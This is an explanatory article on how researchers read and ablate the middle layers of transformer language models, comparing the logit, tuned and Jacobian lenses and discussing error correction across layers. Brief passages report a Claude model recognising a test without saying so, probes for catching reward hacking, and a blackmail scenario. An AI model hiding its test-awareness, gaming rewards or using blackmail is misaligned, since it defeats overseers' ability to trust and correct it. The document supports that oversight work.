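# Error correction across the layers of language models, and what it means for reading intermediate representations

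## How a transformer's layers build an answer, and how researchers read and remove parts of them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, in which the text passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96) and each layer adds a contribution to a running result. Besides adding detail, later layers often replace an early guess, cancel something that an earlier layer contributed, or compensate for a part that a researcher has switched off. This is error correction only in a loose sense, since the earlier contribution may not have been wrong.

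This subject matters in practice because people now inspect models by reading their middle layers, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool Anthropic used, which translates a model's internal state into sentences, and reports that it revealed cases where Claude took a situation for a test without saying so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that such tools have become more urgent at Anthropic because, as models grow more capable, more of their reasoning may happen without appearing in the text they write, where an overseer who reads only the text will miss it. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. How far inspectors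 can trust what they read in the middle layers depends on what the later layers do with that information.

### The residual stream

At each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and they describe it as a communication channel between layers.

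A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads work in parallel, and each copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current token. The MLP works on one token at a time. It expands the token's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model predicts the next word from the stream at "in". That stream starts as the embedding of "in", a learned list of numbers for that token, so information about the Colosseum can reach it only through attention.

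Both parts of a layer add their output to the stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ the combined output of that layer's heads and $m_\ell$ the output of its MLP, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

and after the last layer, $L$, the stream is the embedding plus everything that any layer has written:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

Layers add to this sum without overwriting it, so a later layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding the negative of that output. Otherwise, the information stays in the stream to the end. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads delete information this way.

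To make a prediction, the model first normalises the final stream. In RMSNorm, a common variant, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, $\sigma$, and rescales each entry by a learned factor. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

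If $\sigma$ is held fixed at its value on a given prompt, everything after the last layer is linear, and the logit of any token is a sum of one term for each component that wrote to the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds to the stream, from a whole attention layer down to one neuron. Saying that a head writes 2 logits for "Rome" means that the head's term in the sum for "Rome" is 2. Researchers prefer to count in logits because probabilities distort the contribution of a single component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the same 2 logits can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

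### Reading a layer

An activation is a vector of values at some point inside the model, such as the stream after layer 20 or the output of one head. A readout is any method that turns an activation into something a person can interpret. The logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens turn the stream into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, and the tool in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit produces sentences.

A probe is a small classifier that assigns a label to a model's activation. To build one, a researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input for the property of interest (such as positive or negative sentiment), and fits weights that predict the label from the activation. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a cut-off. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for catching a model while it is reward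 hacking, which means cheating at its task to earn a good score.

An accurate probe shows that an activation contains enough information to predict the property, but not that the model uses that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that an activation can hold information that is "leftover" from earlier processing and that later computation never uses. This can happen because what a layer writes to the stream stays there after its last use unless something cancels it.

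### Removing a part

To find out what a model uses, researchers can perform an ablation, in which they replace a component's output partway through a run, let the remaining layers continue, and see how the answer changes. The result depends on what they replace the output with.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for this kind of analysis, cautions that zeros take the model outside its normal range of states. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which is somewhat less arbitrary. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text. Rushing and Nanda draw that text from the kind of data the model trained on, so it is probably unrelated to the prompt. The substitute is realistic but noisy.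 In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew on 15 alternative prompts and found large differences between the substitutes.

Activation patching also takes its replacement from another input, usually one chosen to differ from the first in one known respect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with the saved one. The researcher compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with and without the swap, and repeats this for every MLP in the model. If a swap moves the answer toward "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The method does not detect parts that only encode that the text is in English or concerns a location, because both prompts share those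 properties. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would identify the parts that encode language.

The result is usually a matter of degree. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a paper on how models count letters, pairs the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" with a corrupted one about the word "ada". It copies activations from the apple run into the ada run, one at a time, and scores each by the share of the lost performance that it restores. If $s$ measures how well the model does on the answer that is right for "apple", the score is

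$$\frac{s(\text{ada, patched}) - s(\text{ada})}{s(\text{apple}) - s(\text{ada})}.$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it brought the clean performance back in full.

Patching activations from the clean run into the corrupted one shows which of them are enough to restore the answer. Patching in the opposite direction shows which ones the answer needs, and the two results can disagree. Suppose either of two heads is sufficient for the right answer. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting only one in a clean run changes nothing, because the other is still sufficient. An ablation study that removed one head at a time would therefore make both heads look unimportant.

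### Direct and total effect

There are thus two ways to put a number on a component's importance. A researcher can look up its term in the sum that makes up the logit, or remove it and watch the logit change. McGrath and colleagues tie both to definitions from causal inference. Let $Y$ be the logit of the token of interest, $z$ the normal output of component $Z$, and $z'$ the replacement. The total effect of the swap is

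$$TE = Y(Z = z') - Y(Z = z),$$

with all later components free to respond. For the direct effect, every other component, $M$, stays at the value $m$ that it had in the undamaged run:

$$DE = Y(Z = z',\, M = m) - Y(Z = z).$$

With everything else frozen, including $\sigma$, all the other terms in the logit cancel, leaving the difference between what $z'$ and $z$ contribute to the token's logit. If $z'$ is zero, the direct effect is minus the component's own contribution, which can be computed from one ordinary run without ablating the component. Both effects are negative for a component that helps. Rushing and Nanda reverse the sign and define a component's direct effect as the logits it contributes to the correct token. The figures below for both effects follow that convention.

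The difference between the two effects comes from the later components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the total effect as the sum of the direct effect and an indirect effect, which travels through other parts of the model. For most prompts and layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, so later components were offsetting some of the loss. One would expect them to add to it, because they lose an input they relied on.

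### The same two numbers from different mechanisms

A constructed example shows why the two effects are not enough to identify that something. The example ignores normalisation. An early component, A, adds 2 to a token's logit. One later component, B, responds to A, and nothing else affects the token.

In the erasure case, B writes −0.7 times whatever A wrote. When A writes 2 logits, B writes −1.4 and the output is 0.6. Without A, B has nothing to cancel, so it writes nothing and the output is 0.

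In the backup case, B writes 1.4 minus 0.7 times what A wrote. With A in place, the two terms cancel, so B writes nothing and the output is 2. Without A, B writes 1.4, which becomes the output.

| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| B's rule | −0.7A | 1.4 − 0.7A |
| B writes, with A present | −1.4 | 0 |
| Output with A | 0.6 | 2 |
| B writes, with A removed | 0 | 1.4 |
| Output without A | 0 | 1.4 |
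| Direct effect of A | 2 | 2 |
| Total effect of A | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In both cases, A has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.6, so the gap between them, which Rushing and Nanda use as their measure of self-repair, is 1.4. But in the erasure case B cancels most of A's contribution whether or not the model is damaged, while in the backup case the model uses all of A's contribution and B replaces most of it only if A is removed. The measurements match because B's two rules differ only by a constant, which drops out when an ablation compares the damaged and undamaged runs. Repeating the ablation more carefully would therefore not distinguish the cases, but looking at B in the undamaged run would, since B writes −1.4 there in the erasure case and nothing in the backup case.

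The example is a partial version of a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, in which removing the first component does not change the output. In the toy model, the second component either cancels the first completely, so that the output is always zero, or outputs nothing until the first is removed and then supplies the full amount. Real models compensate only partially. In the middle layers of the language model they studied, McGrath and colleagues found that the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit, which is close to the example's factor of 0.7.

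### Four kinds of correction

Later layers do four things that are easy to confuse. Revision means that they replace the token an early readout ranked first. Erasure means that a later component cancels part of what an earlier one wrote in an intact model; the post *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution* calls a version of this clean-up. Compensation after removal, or backup, means that later components change their output when a researcher ablates an earlier one, making up part of the loss. Damping means that a small disturbance to an activation barely changes the later layers or the output.

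Revision and erasure happen during ordinary use, which is when an auditor reads the model. Compensation and damping appear when someone disturbs the model, as an auditor would to check a reading.

Suppose the auditor reads the stream just after A has written to it, and the readout shows a token with 2 logits of support. This reading is accurate in both constructed cases. In the erasure case, though, 70% of that support is gone by the time the model answers. In the backup case all of it survives, but the model would have kept most of it without A. If the auditor removes A and the answer stays the same, A's information may still have been used, because Barez and colleagues caution that a redundant copy or another route through the model may have preserved the answer. The auditor can therefore read the stream correctly and run the experiment properly, and still not know whether a word or label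 read from a middle layer shows what the output depends on.

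## Three ways to turn a middle layer into words: the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens

A language model converts only its final residual stream into words. To get words from a middle layer, a researcher has to decide how to handle the layers after it. The logit lens skips them. The tuned lens replaces them with a map trained to predict the model's final output. The Jacobian lens replaces them with the average effect that a small change at the middle layer has on the final residual stream. The three lenses measure different things, so they can give three different top words for the same activation.

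### The logit lens

The oldest of the three comes from a blog post by a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). It treats the stream after layer $\ell$ as if it were the final stream, applying the model's own final normalisation, then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, then the softmax:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The logit lens treats everything the later layers write as zero, so it shows which token the model would output if it stopped at the layer being read.

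The logit lens isn't guaranteed to give a sensible answer, because a model could rotate the stream into new coordinates at every layer and still compute the same output. The unembedding would then turn every middle layer into nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so information stays in the same coordinates unless a layer moves it. Training also penalised large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right grammatical kind. Later guesses improved, and were often close to the final answer by the middle of the model.

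One of the post's examples shows how much the lens can miss. The text mentions that people say "plasma" to mean a state of matter, then continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word becomes the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the word to copy it, in a form the lens did not show.

The logit lens works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried it on a passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B and got nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the latest input token.

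They also found that the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large dataset, did the same for the model's final output, and compared the two averages by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ match and grows as they move apart. An unbiased lens would score close to zero. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two models of very different sizes, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. A token can therefore rank high in a middle layer because the lens favours it on every text. When it drops out of the ranking further up, an observer could mistake the end of the bias for a change in the model's prediction.

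Belrose and colleagues attribute the problem to two causes. What the later layers add to the stream does not average to zero, so skipping them removes a constant that is normally part of the unembedding's input. The way the stream's coordinates vary together also changes steadily with depth, and often sharply at the last layer.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds one correction for each cause. Before applying the logit lens, it multiplies the stream by a matrix $T_\ell$, which changes coordinates, and adds a vector $b_\ell$, which stands in for the missing constant:

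$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(T_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

A map of this form, a matrix followed by a constant shift, is an affine map. Each layer has its own. To find it, the researchers leave the model unchanged, run it on ordinary text, and adjust $T_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average of

$$D_{KL}\big(\text{final output}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big).$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final output, whether or not that output is correct. It therefore estimates what the model will probably output, given the hidden state at a particular layer.

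Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses by perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts text (a perplexity of 20 is as bad as choosing evenly among 20 tokens). The tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens across the models they tried, which had up to 20 billion parameters. A tuned lens map trained on one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with a modest loss. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with a loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text.

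A trained lens can predict the output from features that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. First, they found the direction in the stream whose removal changes the lens's output most, then the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model's stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Second, they tested whether the lens's and model's outputs change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text and compared the resulting shifts in the two outputs. The shifts agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the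 logit lens.

These tests make it unlikely that the lens relies on features the model doesn't use, but they don't show whether the word it displays is already in the layer. Suppose a stream contains "spider" and the fact that the question is about legs, and later layers will combine them into "eight". A lens that outputs "eight" at this point uses the same features the model will use, so it would do well in both tests even though the model has not yet computed the answer.

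### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a lens designed to show such intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final stream changes when entry $j$ of the middle stream changes slightly.

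They run the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. In every text, they compute how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final stream at that position and at every later one, $t'$. Averaging over both positions and over all the texts gives a single matrix for the layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

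To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then proceed as in the logit lens:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The method needs no labels and no training towards a target output.

The Jacobian for a single text mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its particular use of the concept in that text. Averaging over many texts is meant to isolate the general tendency. The ranking then shows which tokens an activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across contexts. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic",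 then "nine" in later layers, then "seven", none of which appeared in the copied text.

In the last few layers, the ranking switched to "edly", the token that would complete "crookedly". This pattern is general. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise until about layer 38, then show concepts that persist over several tokens until about layer 92, and after that predict the next token.

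Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the readout is noisy in the first third of the layers because of the model itself or because the lens fails there. Some evidence suggests that the lens fails. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimated the error from replacing the later layers of Qwen3-8B with an average Jacobian, and the error was largest in the early layers, which are furthest from the output. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant called the R-Lens, which limits the build-up of errors as derivatives pass back through the model and reads earlier layers more cleanly. A noisy early readout is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

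Even where the lens works, it favours certain information. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens picks out directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant from one token position to the next, and has consistent effects in different contexts. Information that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it in others can average out, even if the model uses it heavily. The lens can also label only concepts that fit in a single token. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a scenario involving blackmail, the word "blackmail" appeared only as the fragment "black".

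### The three lenses on one example

In the previous section's constructed example, a component A writes 2 logits for a token and a later component B responds to A. If A writes $a$ logits, the output is $0.3a$ in the erasure case and $1.4 + 0.3a$ in the backup case. Suppose an auditor applies each lens after A writes and before B runs.

The logit lens leaves B out and reads 2 in both cases. The Jacobian lens multiplies the slope of the output with respect to $a$, which is 0.3 in both cases, by 2 and gives 0.6. The constant 1.4 drops out because it does not change with $a$. A tuned lens has both a slope and a constant. If A's output varied over the training texts, the tuned lens will have learned the slope 0.3 and the right constant for each case. With a constant of 0 for erasure it reads 0.6, and with 1.4 for backup it reads 2.

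| Reading just after A | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 2 | 2 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tuned lens | 0.6 | 2 |
| Model's final output | 0.6 | 2 |

In this simple setting, the logit lens gives A's direct effect, the Jacobian lens gives its total effect, and the tuned lens gives the output. Only the tuned lens distinguishes the two cases, but its reading can include support for the token that later layers have yet to add. Suppose that on another text A writes nothing. In the backup case, the tuned lens then reads 1.4, although the stream contains no support for the token until B adds the 1.4. This happens because a lens trained on the final output includes the corrections that later layers usually make.

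The Jacobian lens looks ahead too, though less far. In the erasure case, the stream holds 2 logits and the lens reads 0.6, because its slope already includes B's response. That slope is also an average. If B erased A's output in half of all contexts and did nothing in the rest, the slopes would be 0.3 and 1, with a mean of 0.65. The lens would read 1.3 everywhere, while the model's output would be 0.6 or 2. (In a real lens, the normalisation step rescales the whole vector, so the absolute numbers mean little. What counts is how the corrections change one token's score relative to the others.)

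### Which lens finds the intermediate steps?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted a word as found if it was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results over a range of $k$. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including multi-step factual questions, and substantial on the other four, which included arithmetic and rhyming poetry. The tuned lens came last. It found almost none of the words on two sets, in both of which the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

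One prompt leads to the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments of words below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower. The tuned lens does the same in the constructed example, where it shows a contribution before any component has made it.

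When Gurnee and colleagues instead scored the lenses on how well they match the model's next-token distribution, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the model. In the earliest layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. The tuned lens's matrix there was close to the identity, so without the constant the two lenses gave nearly the same readouts. The constant is the same for every text, so this improvement comes from how common tokens are in general rather than from the text being read.

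The intermediate-word test is easier than an audit because the researchers knew which word to look for and accepted it at any layer. An auditor usually has a long list of words and doesn't know which one is right. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens varies between models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for answers that Minerva-7B represents but suppresses. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens detected them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. At other depths, the Jacobian lens led by two or three prompts. The gap can be wider in early layers. At 16% of depth, on a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens already listed rival painters while the logit lens listed nothing related. From 64% onwards, the two readouts for that question were almost indistinguishable.

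Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens has given them no useful signal beyond what the other two provide. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), however, reports a case where it helped. In a transformer built so that its units would be easy to interpret, a tuned lens showed the abstract computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens did. The lens may have translated something already in the layer, or it may have predicted a later result. Finding out which would take an experiment on the model itself.

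### Why would a Jacobian do better than a regression?

Training a tuned lens is a kind of regression that fits a map from a middle layer to the output over many examples. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026), who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that a Jacobian should do better. In his account, a regression finds whatever tends to follow from a concept, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal increase in the concept, which is too small to set off further nonlinear processing, so the lens should show only what the activation contains.

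The difficulty is that the two methods can give the same matrix. Yan and colleagues apply a result from statistics known as Stein's lemma. If the activations $h$ follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the output is a smooth function $f(h)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope that a least-squares regression would find. For $f(x) = x^3$, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3 if $x$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution. If $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 and the slope is 0.6. Small steps therefore do not by themselves make the methods differ. Any difference must come from the shape of the distribution or from something else that the lemma leaves out.

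A small step also goes through later processing, because the derivative passes through every later layer. This is why the Jacobian lens in the constructed example gives 0.6 rather than the 2 that A wrote. In that example, the two methods agree on the slope and differ only in the constant, which a Jacobian lens does not have.

A narrower version of Nanda's argument still holds, however. The final stream depends on other token positions as well as on the activation under study. Suppose that an earlier token's stream carries a signal that always equals A's output, and a later attention head adds this signal to the logit. A regression on A alone gives a slope of 1.3, because the slope includes both contributions. The Jacobian is still 0.3, because it is computed with the other position held fixed. Gurnee and colleagues note the same gap when they use Stein's lemma. It arises because the output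 depends on more than one activation and the activations are not Gaussian.

They use it to justify another readout, the template lens, which incidentally tests Nanda's explanation. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages and adjusted the result for the general spread of activations. This method is correlational, like the tuned lens. On 50 prompts with single-token intermediate words, it found those words slightly more often than the Jacobian lens did, although it sometimes produced the final answer too early, in the early layers. Correlational fitting alone therefore cannot explain why the tuned lens did so badly.

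The choice of target may explain part of the difference between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens learns to predict only the next token, while the Jacobian lens also counts effects on all later positions. In Nanda's reading of Anthropic's tests, most of the Jacobian lens's gain over the logit lens comes from those later positions, because versions restricted to the current position do only mildly better than the logit lens. Results from Yan and colleagues suggest that later positions matter less. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate word was in the top ten. On Qwen3-8B, the standard Jacobian lens averaged 18.7, and a version that kept only effects on the same position averaged 17.1. Keeping the strongest fifth of all position pairs raised the average to 22.1. A regression trained on the same present and future positions as the Jacobian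 lens would be a fairer comparison than the tuned lens.

### Replications on other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts and reproduced the core claims. A sample that small is reasonable, since Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 texts were enough to beat the other two lenses. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model with 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24. The logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26.

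When tried on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's eventual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. A coding error is an unlikely cause, because the program reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, and its derivatives matched direct measurements on the network. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 changed little. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the fit improved the next token's typical rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far worse than with the logit lens.

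Most of this is compatible with the success on Qwen. The main GPT-2 test scored agreement with the next token, and the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three on that measure in Sonnet 4.5. A lens also scores better on this test if it ranks common tokens highly. After the replicator subtracted a shared bias towards common tokens, the logit lens's rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, though it kept its lead. GPT-2 is also the model on which nostalgebraist developed the logit lens, and the lens works unusually well on it.

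The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the words one to five tokens further on, by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small. (Nats measure log-probability, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.) This second GPT-2 result is harder to explain away, because a lens built from effects on future positions should have had an advantage there. Still, the GPT-2 study did not test whether the lens can find intermediate steps that a model never writes down, which is a different task from predicting later words in a text. The study's largest model had 355 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Gemma 3 4B, so the lens may need a larger model, or it may be poor at predicting later words at any size. Running the intermediate-word test on GPT-2 and the later-word test on Qwen would help to separate these explanations.

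## Later layers that replace the early top prediction

When a lens ranks a token first at an early layer, the model's final output usually ranks a different token first. This change is hard to interpret because the token the lens showed may never have been the model's prediction.

### How often an early top token survives

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured revision in GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had each model predict the next token, and used a tuned lens to find the top token at every layer. Their "decision flip rate" for layer $\ell$ is the share of texts on which that token differs from the model's final choice:

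$$\text{flip}_\ell = P\big(\text{top token of TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) \neq \text{top token of the final output}\big).$$

In early layers the rate was roughly 60 to 80%, and it fell with depth.

Early top tokens were also unusually common words. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia text and about a third of Pythia 6.9B's final predictions, but more than 75% of the top tokens at its first layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these. When the first layer's top token was not among the hundred most frequent, later layers almost always replaced it.

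Gupta and colleagues call their account "Guess-then-Refine". In the first layers, attention has gathered little of the context, and the residual stream has not yet reached the middle MLPs, which hold much of the model's factual knowledge. With so little information, a common word is the best guess, and later layers replace it with one that fits the text.

The flip rate does not measure whether a revision improved the answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the top token at each layer of a small 12-layer model with the actual next token, over 204,800 tokens. With a tuned lens, accuracy rose from 9% after the first layer to 39% after the last. But the right token ranked first at one or more layers in 47% of cases, so in about 8% of cases later layers replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Some of those early correct predictions must have been luck, since a lens that often predicts common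 words will often be right by chance.

### Does the early guess belong to the model or to the lens?

Luck of this kind points to a difficulty for the guess-then-refine account, because the tuned lens learns to match the model's final output. Suppose that a layer holds no information about the next token. The lens must still produce some distribution $q$, and without information it has to use the same one for every text. If $p_x$ is the model's final output on text $x$, and $\bar p$ is the average of those outputs over all texts, the training loss is

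$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q)\big] = C - \sum_v \bar p(v)\log q(v),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $q$. The loss is smallest when $q = \bar p$, so the lens learns the model's average output. If that average gives "the" 5% and every other token less, the lens will rank "the" first on every text, although nothing in the layer favours "the".

A lens whose output didn't depend on the text would also have a high flip rate. The ten most common tokens make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions, so a lens that always showed the same one of them would disagree with the final output at least two-thirds of the time, a range that includes the observed 80%.

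In real models, early layers contain some information about the next token, because the latest token is evidence of what may follow. The objection is therefore about how much information they contain, and Gupta and colleagues ran several checks on it.

They first averaged, over many texts, the probability that the tuned lens gave each token, and found that it matched the average in the model's final output, even in early layers. They concluded that the lens does not put extra probability on common tokens. However, by the derivation above, a lens with no information would produce the same match, because it reproduces $\bar p$, so the match cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

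They also argue that if the dominance of common tokens were an artefact of training, it would appear at every layer, since each layer's lens is trained with the same loss, yet it appears only in the early layers. But a lens defaults to common tokens only where the layer provides little information, so the artefact would also be limited to the early layers.

Their most direct test was to retrain the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so its heavy weight in training cannot be the whole reason it ranks so high. But the other common tokens kept their full weight, and the lens computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a single vector with far fewer entries, so training that raises "a" and "of" may also raise "the". Cutting the weight of all the common tokens at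 once would have been a stronger test.

A lens that consists only of a constant, or one trained on activations shuffled between texts, would give a baseline for the top tokens and the flip rate. Gupta and colleagues ran neither. The closest evidence, Anthropic's comparison of lenses on Sonnet 4.5, supports the objection because the tuned lens's early advantage came almost entirely from its constant. When Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to their own models, the early top tokens were mostly rare ones. The logit lens is unreliable at that depth, so this is weak evidence that the models favour rare words. But it leaves the tuned lens as the only evidence for an early guess of "the". It is safer to conclude that early layers contain little of what will determine the next token.

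The same doubt applies to a finding about parts of speech. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Gupta and colleagues infer that easy words need fewer layers. A lens that defaults to common words would also produce this pattern, because it would show determiners in early layers whether or not one comes next.

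The results on factual answers are harder to explain away, since a city's name is not a default guess. In three-token answers, the first token emerged around layer 27 of Pythia's 32 layers, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This makes sense if most of the computation goes into choosing the answer, since predicting "City" takes little more once "New York" is in the text.

### What the second half of the layers contributes

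Skipping a layer gives evidence about revision that does not depend on a lens. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths word problems. They ran each prompt normally, then again with one layer left out, so that the next layer received the stream as it was before the skipped layer. If a later layer $\ell$ adds $c_\ell$ to the stream in the normal run and $\bar c_\ell$ in the second, the effect of the skip on that layer is

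$$\frac{\lVert c_\ell - \bar c_\ell\rVert}{\lVert c_\ell\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means the later layer's computation did not change. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that even a rarely used dependence would show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed their contributions much less, although these layers mattered about as much as earlier ones for the output probabilities. In a second version of the experiment, a layer was skipped only up to a certain token. Skipping one in the second half then had almost no effect on the tokens after it, except for a few layers at the very top.

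Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the second half of the model mostly refine the probability distribution for the current token, and that they work largely independently of one another instead of building intermediate results for later use. This is close to the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer slightly improves a running prediction.

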